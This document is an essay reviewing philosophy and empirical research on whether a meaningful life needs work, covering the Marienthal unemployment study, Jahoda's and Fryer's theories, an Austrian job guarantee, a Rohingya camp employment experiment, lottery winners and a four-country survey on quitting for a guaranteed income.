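# Whether a meaningful life needs work, and what curiosity, social ties and accomplishment can supply instead

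## What "work" and "meaning" mean, and four versions of the claim

Many adults in modern societies believe that a life without work would lack meaning. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people who live without paid work, cites a recent American poll in which 67 percent of respondents agreed that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Some leading economists share the belief. Daron Acemoglu of MIT has written that good jobs are necessary for "a meaningful, fulfilling life", and *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) collects several similar remarks. The belief has long had opponents. Bertrand Russell complained in 1932 that reverence for work had made people appreciate leisure less, and in 1985 the anarchist Bob Black opened an essay with the words "No one should ever work." The dispute has become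 more practical now that AI systems can do many of the tasks that people are paid to do.

Black and Acemoglu disagree less than they seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, Black defined work as forced labour, so abolishing it would still leave people free to bake, build and nurse by choice. Acemoglu had good jobs in mind. Whether a meaningful life needs work depends heavily on what counts as work, and just as heavily on what counts as meaning.

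### Paid work, unpaid work and play

In the broad sense, work is effort aimed at producing something useful to oneself or others, whether or not it is paid. Paid work, or a job in everyday speech, earns a wage or other income. A father who stays at home with two small children works all day in the broad sense without having a job. Philosophers mostly use the broad sense. Tyssedal (2023), in *Work Is Meaningful If There Are Good Reasons to Do It*, finds that the many competing definitions agree that work is a means to some further end, and he counts housework, care and volunteering as work, along with most jobs. Jobs with an employer and a more or less permanent contract are largely a product of industrial society, and over half of all workers in Africa and South Asia are still self-employed.

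Two friends who play chess on a Sunday afternoon are not working in either sense. They make an effort, perhaps a considerable one, but they aim at nothing useful. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on work offers a test based on whether someone else could do the activity for you, since nobody can hire another person to sunbathe for him. The father could hire a nanny to make the children's lunch, but neither friend could pay someone to enjoy the game in his place. Some activities are both work and play. A professional athlete may play for the love of it and still produce something that spectators will pay to watch.

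### What makes a life meaningful

Philosophers who write about meaning in life usually ask what makes one person's life significant or worth living, rather than why humanity or the universe exists. Thaddeus Metz sets out what most of them agree on in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026). Meaning is good for its own sake, it comes in degrees, and its standard examples are loving relationships, inquiry and creativity. It also differs from happiness. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give a person any experience. Someone inside it could be thoroughly happy, yet very few philosophers would call that life meaningful.

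On subjective accounts, a person's life has meaning when she achieves, or cares deeply about, whatever matters to her. Richard Taylor argued for this view using the Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever, though it always rolled back down. Taylor imagined that the gods took pity and put a substance in his veins that made him love rolling stones above everything else. He thought this Sisyphus would have a very good life. The view explains why people look for something to get up for, and it needs no theory of what is really valuable. It also implies that a man could make his life meaningful by keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, if he cared enough. Some subjectivists accept that result, while others restrict the kind of caring that counts.

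On objective accounts, the activity itself must have value, whatever the person feels about it. Some objectivists count only the good a person does in the world. Others, including Metz, think that caring about the activity adds meaning but that a life can have some meaning without it. His example is a Mother Teresa who finds her charity work boring and feels no connection with it. He thinks her life would still have some meaning, and would have more if she took pride in the work.

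Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on it by creating, protecting or practising what she loves. The contented Sisyphus lacks meaning because nothing comes of rolling his stone. The drug has either made him see value that is not there or dulled him so much that he cannot notice its absence. Usefulness alone is not enough either. Wolf imagines that the rolling stone happens to scare off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. If Sisyphus neither knows nor cares, his life is no more meaningful than before. She says something similar of assembly-line workers and conscripted soldiers, who may know that their work is valuable and still reasonably feel that something is missing. On her account, even useful work does not guarantee meaning.

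Wolf counts many things as worthwhile, including philosophy, basketball, the cello, a garden, and caring for a disabled partner or ageing parent. She excludes a life devoted to sudoku or to copying out *War and Peace* by hand. She says "no one in particular" decides what is worthwhile, and admits that philosophers have no satisfactory theory of objective value. Her working rule is that almost anything many people have valued over a long time probably is valuable. Chess easily passes this test, but it has a good deal in common with sudoku. Whether a life of games or private curiosity can be meaningful depends a lot on whether one gives more weight to how long people have valued chess or to its similarity to sudoku.

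If Wolf is right, people can be mistaken about the meaning of their own lives. Tolstoy went through a period when he could see no value in his books. In *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, Mortimer considers the opposite case, drawing on interviews with zookeepers who had given up income, status and family time for the job and who explained its meaning by pointing to conservation. Mortimer argues that if their work had in fact harmed conservation, they would surely agree that they had been wrong about its meaning, however fulfilled they had felt. He also imagines a job of pointless drudgery that comes with a pill to make it feel profound. Someone looking for meaningful work could sensibly turn down the job.

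### What researchers measure

A questionnaire can measure felt meaning, a person's own sense that her life has purpose and matters, but it cannot settle whether a zookeeper who has that sense is right. Most studies of people without jobs do not measure felt meaning, because the researchers were interested in happiness or health. Chan and colleagues sort the usual measures into several dimensions of wellbeing, including physical and cognitive health, four of which bear most closely on meaning.

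| Dimension | What it covers | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily mood | The balance of good and bad feelings | People rate their current or recent feelings |
| Life satisfaction | A person's verdict on life as a whole, usually against some standard or ideal | People rate their agreement with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" |
| Sense of purpose | Meaning, personal growth and autonomy | People rate themselves on each of these |
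| Mental health | Distress and disorder | Screening questionnaires, or diagnoses of anxiety and depression |

Mood, life satisfaction and purpose can change separately. Some researchers have found that unemployed people's day-to-day mood is on average about as good as that of people with jobs, because they have more time for leisure, but their life satisfaction is clearly lower. One likely reason is that people judge their lives against what they think those lives should be, and for most adults that includes having a job. Over 90 percent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, yet pooled studies link retirement to a small drop in purpose and related qualities. People who leave exhausting jobs with little autonomy, however, often gain purpose.

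A fall in life satisfaction after a layoff and contentment in retirement are both weak evidence about meaning. Sense-of-purpose scores come closest to measuring felt meaning, but they often also reflect autonomy and self-acceptance, which may change for other reasons.

### Four claims in one sentence

"A meaningful life needs work" can express at least four claims, and different evidence would refute each of them.

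The conceptual claim is that no life without work could be meaningful. One coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute it. If "work" means paid work, a woman without a job who spends decades nursing her disabled husband is a counterexample, since Wolf treats that kind of devotion as a clear source of meaning. But nursing is work in the broad sense, so a critic of the broader claim needs someone whose days consist of friendship, play and study for its own sake. Wolf's account has room for such a life, though she thinks usefulness makes an activity a better candidate for giving life meaning. Philosophers who find meaning only in the good a person does for others have more reason to reject this counterexample, because deliberate effort to benefit others is close to what work is. By contrast, a few argue that being loved, or even rest, can give a life some meaning; Metz mentions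 both views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A defender could rescue the claim by counting every worthwhile activity as work, including friendship, but the claim would then have no bearing on whether anybody needs a job.

Survey results cannot settle that argument, since a satisfied person might be in the position of the drugged Sisyphus. They matter much more for the psychological claim, that people by nature lose their sense of meaning without work. One person who is happy without work proves little against this claim, just as one person who thrives on four hours of sleep does not show that people in general can. Refuting it would take large, fairly ordinary groups who live without work for years and keep their sense of purpose, preferably in more than one culture. The claim is also hard to confirm, because people who lose a job usually lose income and standing too, and most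 of them still cook, clean and look after relatives, so they have not stopped working in the broad sense.

The conditional claim is that people need work for meaning in societies that organise respect and daily life around jobs. On this view, joblessness is harmful because of the norm to work, the social expectation that an able-bodied adult should have a job. Testing this claim requires evidence about whole societies or large communities. It would be false if, in places with a strong norm, people without jobs felt as much purpose as their neighbours with jobs. If jobless people fared just as badly where nobody expected them to have a job, the norm would not explain the harm, and the psychological claim would look more plausible.

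The remaining version is the one-source claim, that work is one source of meaning among several and others can replace it. It would fail if people with close friends, absorbing interests and real accomplishments still regularly lost their sense of purpose when they stopped working. A job is hard to replace because it supplies several things at once. The chapter *The Philosophy of Work* lists four that a good job provides: needed goods and services, income, sociability and significance. Tyssedal illustrates the difference between the last two with two laboratory technicians. One does meaningful work because it helps to develop a vaccine, while the other finds meaning at work because she has good friends among her colleagues. The second could leave and, with luck, keep her friends, but the first would have to find something else as worth doing as the vaccine.

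Some survey evidence fits the one-source claim. When researchers asked adults in seventeen advanced economies what gave their lives meaning, 25 percent mentioned their occupation or career, and in twelve of the countries it was among the three most common topics. But the answers do not show whether the people who mentioned work could have found a substitute, and some of them may have had an adaptive preference, formed because the alternatives were closed off.

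Susskind uses that survey in a wider review of economics, political philosophy and psychology, which treats "work" as paid work throughout. He concludes that the link between work and meaning is "highly contingent", meaning that it varies with the person, the period, the place and the kind of work available. Aristotle thought the life of an artisan or tradesman ignoble and unfit for a citizen. Marx thought that factory labour estranged people from themselves, but that they could flourish through work under their own control. In modern American surveys, almost 70 percent of workers are not engaged in their jobs, and in Britain nearly 40 percent of people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Susskind argues that where work does give people meaning, it is a sufficient condition for meaning but "certainly not a necessary" one.

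This variety is evidence against treating the need for a job as obvious, but it is weaker evidence against the psychological claim. Aristotle's remark shows how one philosopher regarded manual labour, but not whether leisured Athenians felt their own lives were meaningful. The modern surveys of bored workers measure how people feel in their jobs, so they can't show how the same people would feel without one.

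Susskind also questions whether the link between work and meaning would hold in a post-work society, where most people would neither need nor have paid work, since researchers have studied it in societies with jobs at the centre of adult life. The doubt applies both to evidence that people suffer without work and to evidence that they do well without it. Unemployed people today are miserable partly because their neighbours have jobs, and retired people may be content partly because they once had jobs themselves.

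## People who lose their jobs, from Marienthal in 1931 to recent studies

Most of the evidence that people suffer without work comes from the unemployed, and much of the theory about why they suffer goes back to a study of one Austrian village, Marienthal. The village, close to Vienna, depended on a textile factory that shut its last workshops in February 1930. A team of fifteen researchers from Vienna began the study in November 1931. According to *The Marienthal Study*, a history from AGSO, an Austrian archive of sociology, Paul Lazarsfeld directed the project and Marie Jahoda wrote most of the book the next summer. The team found the villagers closer to exhaustion than to revolt, although many of the researchers were socialists, as the history site Migrant Knowledge (2020) notes, and people in the socialist parties of the time tended to think of the unemployed as revolutionaries.

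### Marienthal

For *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel required everyone on their team to do more in the village than observe. They handed out about two hundred pieces of second-hand clothing, ran a dressmaking course that about fifty women attended, and arranged free medical consultations on Saturdays. Asking a hundred families which clothes they needed also gave the researchers access to their homes. They kept a file on each of the 478 families, took down the life histories of 62 people, asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a given day, and had forty families record their meals for a week. They also examined the accounts of the co-operative store, the membership lists of the clubs and the loan records of the library.

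The village was very poor. Most of the families whose files appear in the book lived on relief of about one schilling a day per adult, or the equivalent in children. One family ate meat once a week, and it was horsemeat. According to teaching material from the Austrian radio station Ö1, people also ate cats and dogs.

Although the villagers had plenty of time and the library was well stocked and free, loans fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931. McMurry, an American who wrote about the village in *The Nation* in 1933, thought this was perhaps the best index of its apathy. Families moving away can't fully explain the drop, because the average reader also borrowed fewer books. Most clubs lost members. The exceptions included a cycling club that helped with insurance and a cremation society that spared families the cost of a funeral, which grew by 19 percent. Only seven of the 37 members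 of the local Young Socialist Workers were unemployed, and when one of the branch's officers lost his job, he gave up politics. Some people also informed on their neighbors out of spite. In 1928–29 the authorities received nine anonymous letters accusing villagers of working while on relief, three of them unfounded. In 1930–31 they received 28, of which 21 were unfounded.

The book's image of the "weary" unemployed came partly from watching how fast people walked. Men drifted along the street and kept stopping. Women walked faster because they still had households to run, and Jahoda and colleagues remarked that the women were unpaid rather than unemployed. Many of the women had also worked in the factory, so the village allows a comparison between losing nearly all work and losing only paid work. The comparison is rough because the men could have taken on housework, though few seem to have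 done much. One wife complained that she even had to chop the firewood herself.

The team also sorted families by attitude. Most got by without plans or much hope, like the father who said "One can get along like this as well." Some still planned for the future, some were in despair, and some had let themselves and their children go. Two of the families received the same relief per head, and each had a garden allotment. In one, the father held a political post, neighbours came to him for advice, and he was planning to have his son learn tailoring. In the other, the father had written 130 job applications in a year without a reply, and he now spent half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating. Relief cannot explain the difference between these two men. But the family that had let everything go reported no income.

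In a 1932 report Lazarsfeld explained the common attitude psychologically. As people's means shrank, he wrote, their wants shrank too, so they did not feel the full force of their situation. If he was right, a survey of life satisfaction in Marienthal would have understated the damage, because people would have been judging their lives by a lower standard. He also thought idleness itself had done harm. In the foreword to the 1971 American edition of the Marienthal study, he contrasted the Austrian dole, which left people poor and idle, with New Deal work relief, which left them poor but gave them some tasks.

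The Marienthal study could not test that idea because everyone who lost a job also lost the wage, and the team had no similar village with an open factory for comparison. Lazarsfeld conceded that the team had probably never had good sampling procedures and had worked out its family types by intuition. The extent of the unemployment is also uncertain. The book describes a community "totally unemployed", whereas AGSO puts unemployment at about half the workers and three-quarters of the families.

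### Jahoda's theory and Fryer's reply

Jahoda, who left Austria for Britain, later turned what she had seen into a general theory, which she published in 1982. She called the wage, which is why people take jobs, the manifest benefit of employment. A job also has latent benefits, which neither the worker nor her employer intends. It divides her day into working hours and free ones, brings her into contact with people outside her family, involves her in a shared purpose that she could not achieve alone, gives her a recognised place in society, and keeps her active whether or not she feels like it. Jahoda believed that people have deep-seated needs for all five. She thought that losing these benefits, which people often hadn't noticed their job supplied, did more psychological damage than losing the pay.

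Only the shared purpose comes close to what Wolf means by meaning. The other four are more like conditions that make it easier to lead any organised life. The theory doesn't imply that only a job can provide them, so it is compatible with the one-source claim. A choir offers regular hours, company and a common goal. But people don't need to attend choir practice to pay their rent, and the way Marienthal's clubs emptied suggests that the pressure to turn up may be a large part of what a job provides.

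The psychologist David Fryer thought that Jahoda had put the causes in the wrong order and that the main harm comes from losing income. He argued that financial strain distresses people by leaving them unable to plan for the future or act on their own decisions. The Marienthal records fit his account about as well as hers. One father who had wanted to give his children an education was by then glad that he could still feed them. He had also given up going to concerts in Vienna, which cost money. If someone loses her job but keeps her full wage, Fryer's theory predicts that she will be mostly fine, while Jahoda's predicts that she will still suffer unless she finds the five benefits elsewhere.

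Creed and Macintyre compared the two accounts in a survey of unemployed people in Australia, which Chan and colleagues summarise. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of psychological wellbeing. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. Fryer therefore seems to have been right about the largest factor, and Jahoda right that money does not explain everything. But the researchers surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether, for example, shapeless days had made people depressed or depression had made their days feel shapeless. And because everyone in the sample was unemployed, the researchers could not measure how much better they would have felt in a job.

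### What later studies found

Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009), in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health*, pooled 237 studies that compared people with and without jobs at one point in time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, 34 percent of the unemployed had psychological problems such as depression or anxiety, against 16 percent of people with jobs. That is a big gap, but about two-thirds of the unemployed did not have such problems.

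Some of the gap could arise because people who are ill or depressed are more likely to lose their jobs. Plant closures help test this, because healthy and unhealthy workers alike lose their jobs. Studies of closures and mass layoffs also find that job loss damages mental health and life satisfaction. According to Chan and colleagues, the damage exceeds what the fall in income would predict and grows the longer people stay unemployed.

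In a Danish study of workers who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed, the risk of death was 79 percent higher in the year of the job loss than it would otherwise have been, and still 11 percent higher twenty years later. Suicide rose, as did deaths and hospital stays from traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness. Few people of working age die in any given year, so the 79 percent is a large increase in a small risk. Denmark's generous benefits make it harder to put all of this down to poverty, though the workers would still have lost some income. Because the study measured only deaths and illness, it cannot show how many of these workers felt that their lives no longer had a point and how many had other worries, such as the mortgage.

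Unemployment can also leave what researchers call a scar, a loss of wellbeing that persists after the person finds another job. An American study with newer methods cast doubt on scarring, but a German study that used the same methods found that the harm lasted at least five years after people returned to work. Jahoda's theory doesn't easily explain this lasting harm, because a new job should restore the latent benefits. Fryer's explains it slightly better, since someone who has lost a job may plan less confidently for years afterwards.

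Unlike life satisfaction, day-to-day mood often holds up after people lose a job, because they can spend their former working hours on leisure. The men of Marienthal do not seem to have managed this, perhaps because they had so little money to enjoy their time with. The fall in life satisfaction matters more to the question of meaning than the steady mood does, but the reason for it is unclear. People may miss something that work gave them, or they may rate their lives lower because they think an adult should have a job.

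### When the neighbours are out of work too

If people mark their lives down for the second reason, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. The economist Andrew Clark tested this in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), using seven yearly rounds of a survey of the same British households, which included a questionnaire that screens for mental distress. Unemployed people reported less distress when unemployment in their region was higher, and when a partner or another member of the household was out of work. This pattern was much stronger for men than for women. The pattern held when Clark compared the same people over time, so it does not merely reflect a difference in temperament between people in depressed regions and people elsewhere. He also found that people whose wellbeing fell furthest when they lost a job were less likely to stay unemployed.

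Clark's result counts against the simplest form of the psychological claim. If people by nature lost their sense of meaning without work, an unemployed man should feel no better because his brother-in-law had been laid off too. The result fits the conditional claim better, because where many people are jobless, each of them presumably feels less pressure from the norm to work. Unemployed people also tend to feel better once they reach pension age, when nobody expects them to look for a job.

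Clark's finding that company reduces the harm doesn't refute the psychological claim, because some harm might remain even if nobody had a job. He also measured distress, and a person can be less distressed and still feel that life lacks a purpose. Marienthal came closer to a place where nobody had a job, and its people sank into apathy anyway, though they were also much poorer than unemployed Britons in the 1990s. Jahoda and her colleagues wrote that without studies of partly unemployed communities, they could not say how much an unemployed person in a working town differs from one in a village where everybody is out of work. They did notice that Marienthal showed no signs of mass neurosis and that political quarrels had cooled, probably because everyone was in the same situation.

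### A guaranteed job in the same place

Ninety years after the first study of Marienthal, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, the public employment service of Lower Austria began guaranteeing a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who had helped to design it, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. After about eight weeks of training, participants took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or, in most cases, joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, childcare and renovation for the area. They could also propose projects, and these included a bike trail and a workshop for restoring furniture. The jobs paid at least the agreed minimum wage, around 1,500 euros a month in 2020. Participants could turn a job down and keep their benefits,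 but everyone who was offered one accepted.

For the experiment, the researchers matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education, health and time out of work, then randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first had been working for about two months and the second had just begun training. The questionnaire included a scale that psychologists had built to measure Jahoda's five latent benefits and financial strain.

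| Scale (out of 100; higher is better) | Waiting group | Working group | Probability of so large a gap if the programme had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 44 | 64 | Under 1% |
| Social recognition | 62 | 75 | 3% |
| Regular activity | 56 | 67 | 6% |
| Social contact | 57 | 65 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 55 | 62 | 16% |
| Time structure | 67 | 72 | 17% |

All six scores were higher in the working group, but only money and recognition improved clearly, with regular activity on the borderline. The researchers' later summaries go further. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by the same two economists, reports large improvements in all five latent benefits, and Lehner and Kasy (2025) write in *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing, Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* that participants found their time more structured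 and useful. With 21 people answering in one group and 22 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in purpose or time structure, and it could hardly have established one. Collective purpose, the item closest to felt meaning, rose about half as much as recognition. General wellbeing also improved, but anxiety and depression barely changed in those first months.

As in Creed and Macintyre's survey, money showed the largest effect, which makes the other results harder to interpret. In that first winter the working group had about 390 euros a month more than the waiting group, so some of the gain in wellbeing may be relief at having more to live on. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), puts the rise in participants' income at only 102 euros a month, against programme costs of 237 euros per participant. The researchers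 also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns, and by February 2022 the income gap with them was about a third as large as the gap in the first winter. The gap in the combined score for latent benefits and money was no smaller than before. This is some evidence for Jahoda's view that a job does people good beyond the pay, but it is weak because only 30 percent of the people contacted in the other towns completed the survey, and participants also had social workers and counselling.

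A larger Austrian programme offered up to two years of fully subsidised employment to long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over, which let researchers compare people on either side of the age limit. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (2026) reports that taking part raised unsubsidised employment by 43 percentage points two years after the programme ended, but had no measurable effect on health in the short run. Giving people jobs does not seem to undo the physical harm of losing them, at least not quickly.

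In Gramatneusiedl, some of the improvement came before the jobs started. In February 2021 the waiting group already rated their social status higher than unemployed people in the other towns did, and were more likely to say that their wellbeing had improved. The two groups' incomes were practically the same. Training had begun, which may account for part of the difference, but the waiting group also knew they would have a job in about two months. Jahoda's time structure and regular activity cannot explain much of a gain that arrives this early. Fryer's emphasis on being able to plan for the future explains it better, and so does the norm to work, if people begin to feel respectable again as soon as a job is on its way.

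## Refugees, lottery winners and workers offered money without a job

In Marienthal, people's income and work changed together, both when the factory closed and when the job guarantee began. To separate the effect of money from the effect of work, researchers need people who have one without the other. Such people are rare, but a few studies have found or created them. They include refugees in Bangladesh, lottery winners who may no longer need their jobs, and several thousand workers whom a researcher asked how much money it would take to make them quit.

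### A small job in a refugee camp

Between August and December 2017, about 780,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from western Myanmar, fled a campaign of ethnic cleansing and settled in camps in southern Bangladesh. They have no legal right to take a job there, and military checkpoints make it risky to look for casual work outside the camps. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tested what a job does for people in the camps, who have almost nothing else to fill the day. They recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks. At the start, 78 percent screened positive for depression. Many asked the researchers for *haather kaaj*, handiwork, literally a way to keep one's hands busy.

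The researchers divided 149 blocks of the camps at random into three groups. In 83 blocks, participants got a job for eight weeks. About three days a week, they walked around their block four times a day and counted how many of fifteen neighbours were napping, cooking, queuing for rations and so on. They marked the counts on a sheet of drawings, so they didn't need to be able to read. The job took about two and a half hours a day and paid 150 taka, or about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the counts to plan their services. In another 33 blocks, people received the same 450 taka a week just for answering a five-minute survey. People in the remaining 33 blocks answered the survey for 50 taka. The average participant had savings of 195 taka, and the researchers estimate that the 450 taka at least doubled what a refugee could consume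 in a week.

At the end, the researchers combined seven questionnaire measures into an index of psychosocial wellbeing. The job raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could easily be chance. The table compares each group with the people who got 50 taka on each separate measure. The differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another.

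| Measure (higher is better) | Job | Cash only | Probability of so large a gap between job and cash if both worked equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from depression | 0.24 | 0.01 | Under 1% |
| Freedom from stress | 0.24 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 | 33% |
| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 | 29% |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 | Under 1% |
| Control over one's life | 0.23 | 0.04 | 3% |
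| Feeling of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 | 3% |

These effects are modest by the usual standards, but a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps reduced depression by only 0.15 standard deviations. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and scored higher on memory and arithmetic tests, where it is hard to fake a better result to please a researcher. Six weeks after the job ended, they still reported less stress than the people who had received 50 taka.

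Life satisfaction is the exception, since cash raised it nearly as much as the job did. Many studies of unemployed people rely on that measure, and if Hussam and colleagues had used it alone, they would probably have concluded that money did most of the good. None of the seven measures directly captures felt meaning. Self-worth comes closest, because the researchers asked people to rank themselves on a scale where ten was the most valuable member of their family, and then of their community. People in the job group ranked themselves higher within their families than people in the cash group did.

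Most of that difference came from men. Men who had the job ranked themselves higher in the family, while men who got only cash ranked themselves lower, though neither change was large enough to be certain by itself. Women ranked themselves slightly higher in both cases. Over the whole index, men were also the only group for whom the job was clearly better than cash. With 223 women in the analysis, the experiment can't establish that the sexes differ, but the pattern makes sense in a conservative community where men are supposed to earn the family's living. A man who takes money for doing almost nothing may feel that he is failing at this, while his wife has children and a household to look after either way, as the women of Marienthal did. This fits the conditional claim better than the idea that everyone needs a job by nature.

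The experiment gives less support to some of the latent benefits on Jahoda's list. The researchers gave some workers a calendar with all their working days marked and told the others their schedule week by week. The calendar made no difference, though any regular job brings some structure. Workers had only about half a conversation a day more than the cash group, and the additional conversations came on their days off. Workers reported spending their days much as the other groups did. People who had been idler at the start did not gain more from the job, as would be expected if its main benefit was relief from boredom. Something in the activity itself seems to have helped, however, because a worker's wellbeing dropped by about 0.1 standard deviations with each day since the last shift, and the effect of simply being employed would not have worn off over a few days.

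The result fits Jahoda's account better than Fryer's. If lost income were the main problem, the same 450 taka should have brought the same relief with or without a job. But eight weeks of small payments don't let people plan far ahead, and a permanent income might have done more. The job was also unusually mild. It was part-time and respectable, and nobody risked being fired. Eight weeks of hard labour under a bullying boss might have had a different effect.

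### An offer to work for nothing

When the eight weeks were over, Hussam and colleagues told the workers that the project had little money left and offered them one more week. They asked each worker for the lowest wage they would accept. A draw then set the actual wage, so nobody could gain by overstating their minimum. Ninety-seven percent wanted the week. About 70 percent of all the workers were willing to do it for nothing, though the paper's abstract gives 66 percent. The researchers then offered these people a choice between working the week unpaid and receiving 200 taka, about as much as the average participant's savings, for answering a short survey at the end of it. More than three-quarters preferred the unpaid work. Almost everyone who had signed up then did the work.

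Hope of a better job later might explain some of this. The researchers tried to measure that hope by giving half of the participants a certificate to show to future employers, but the certificate did not improve their wellbeing. Six weeks later, the former workers were no more likely than the cash group to expect a job. The researchers still say they can't rule out that some workers were hoping for one.

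The researchers also point out that the refugees could have organised something similar themselves at any time, but nobody had. They take this as a sign that working for an employer gives a task a particular value. But the task was also useful only because an aid organisation wanted the results. Counting napping neighbours for one's own amusement is not work in any sense. If usefulness was what mattered, the refugees wanted work in the broad sense, and a volunteer project could have given them much the same thing. Most of them no longer insisted on a wage by the unpaid week, which supports this reading.

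The study does not show how much participants would have wanted the work if they had had better things to do. When asked what they preferred to sitting idle, they mentioned spending time with their children, walking, reading scripture and napping. Someone who can go to a library, join a football club or study for a degree might not give up 200 taka for a job counting her neighbours.

### People who win the lottery

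Lottery winners have far more choice, and most keep their jobs. Across several studies of American and Swedish winners, Chan and colleagues found that 85 to 89 percent went on working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars, too little for a forty-year-old to retire on comfortably. In one of the American studies, the average was $7.2 million.

That American study is *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, by Arvey, Harpaz and Liao. They wrote to people who had won prizes in Ohio and Iowa between 1985 and 1999, and analysed the answers of 117 who had not already retired when they won. Sixty-three percent stayed on full-time with the same employer, 14 percent went part-time there or somewhere else, and 10 percent started a business. Seventeen people, or 14.5 percent, stopped working. One of those who stayed was a 64-year-old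 bus driver who had won $20 million and called the prize "just a bonus that came my way".

Winners of large sums were more likely to stop working, and so were people who had disliked their jobs. Older and less educated winners also seemed more likely to stop, though the evidence for this was weak. The researchers focused on work centrality, meaning how important work is in someone's life, which they measured by agreement with statements such as "Life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work." Those who agreed more were less likely to quit, and the link was stronger among people who had won a lot. Opinions about work hardly matter for someone who has won $23,000, the smallest prize in the sample, because the money will run out.

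The headline figure is less reliable than it looks because only 16 percent of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, and the seventeen who quit are too few to say much about who quits. Earlier results for large prizes also vary widely. Arvey and colleagues cite a 1978 study by the sociologist Roy Kaplan in which nearly 80 percent of people who had won a million dollars left their jobs, compared with about a quarter of those who had won $50,000. In Kaplan's 1985 survey of winners, only 11 percent had stopped working.

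Many of the winners who kept working worked less. Chan and colleagues report that Swedish winners often took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and that some cut their hours. They estimate that winners spend about 11 percent of a windfall on free time over their lifetimes. *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, a study of the Dutch State Lottery, also found that winners tended to cut their hours rather than quit. The effect lasted for several years and was concentrated among young single people without children.

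But it's hard to tell how much of this loyalty is to work itself. The American winners were 43 on average when they won, so they had had about two decades to get used to a job, and most of their friends presumably had one too. A winner who quits at 35 will be alone on weekday mornings and will have to explain why he doesn't work, while one who quits at 62 is simply retired. Older winners do seem more willing to quit. The norm to work would explain this, but the same prize also lasts longer for somebody with fewer years to finance. A person may call work central to her life because she has a deep need for it, because everybody around her says so, or because she is rationalising a habit. The researchers also measured work centrality after the win, sometimes more than ten years after, when people who had stayed in their jobs had had plenty of time to come up with reasons. It's somewhat reassuring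 that people who had won more did not rate work as any less central.

Arvey and colleagues compared how much people valued work, not how purposeful their lives felt, so none of this shows whether the seventeen who quit were flourishing or missed their jobs badly.

### What it would take to make people quit

For *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, had the polling organisation More in Common survey 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. He wanted to find out what people get from their jobs besides money, and how much money would make up for losing it. People rated how important various things were to their working lives, from "very important" to "not important at all". Jacobs combined eight of these items into four scores, one each for pay and benefits; purpose, learning and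 contributing to society; belonging and meeting people; and social status. He then grouped workers by their highest score.

Only 26 percent of workers were in the pay group, and the shares were similar for rich and poor workers and for office and manual ones. Countries differed more, with 38 percent in the pay group in the United States and 19 percent in Denmark. The low overall figure is partly due to Jacobs's method. About a third of the people he classified had given their top score to more than one area, and he put them in whichever group had the rarer high score. High scores for pay were the most common, so a worker who rated both pay and purpose "very important" went into the purpose group. Most workers seem to care about something in their jobs besides pay, but many of them care about pay just as much.

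Jacobs then asked workers whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, with their benefits preserved. The offers started at 60 percent of their salary and rose in steps of ten points to 120 percent. Slightly more than half would have quit for 80 percent or less, and about three-quarters for 100 percent or less. One in five would have kept their job even at 120 percent. In India the figure was 29 percent, but the online sample there consisted mostly of graduates in office jobs. In the other three countries it was between 16 and 18 percent.

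A separate question asked what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income instead. They could choose several activities.

| What the worker values most | Share of classified workers | Income at which half would quit (% of salary) | Would refuse even 120% | Would volunteer or care for others | Would look for paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning, contribution | 33% | 90% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
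| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | 45% | 55% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 46% | 39% |

The purpose group was the hardest to buy out, but not by much. After adjusting for income, occupation, age and other differences, Jacobs estimates that its members wanted more than the pay group did, by 2 to 6 percent of their salary. On a salary of $60,000, that's about $1,100 to $3,500 a year. This seems very little if life would have no meaning without work. But nearly a quarter of the purpose group named no price.

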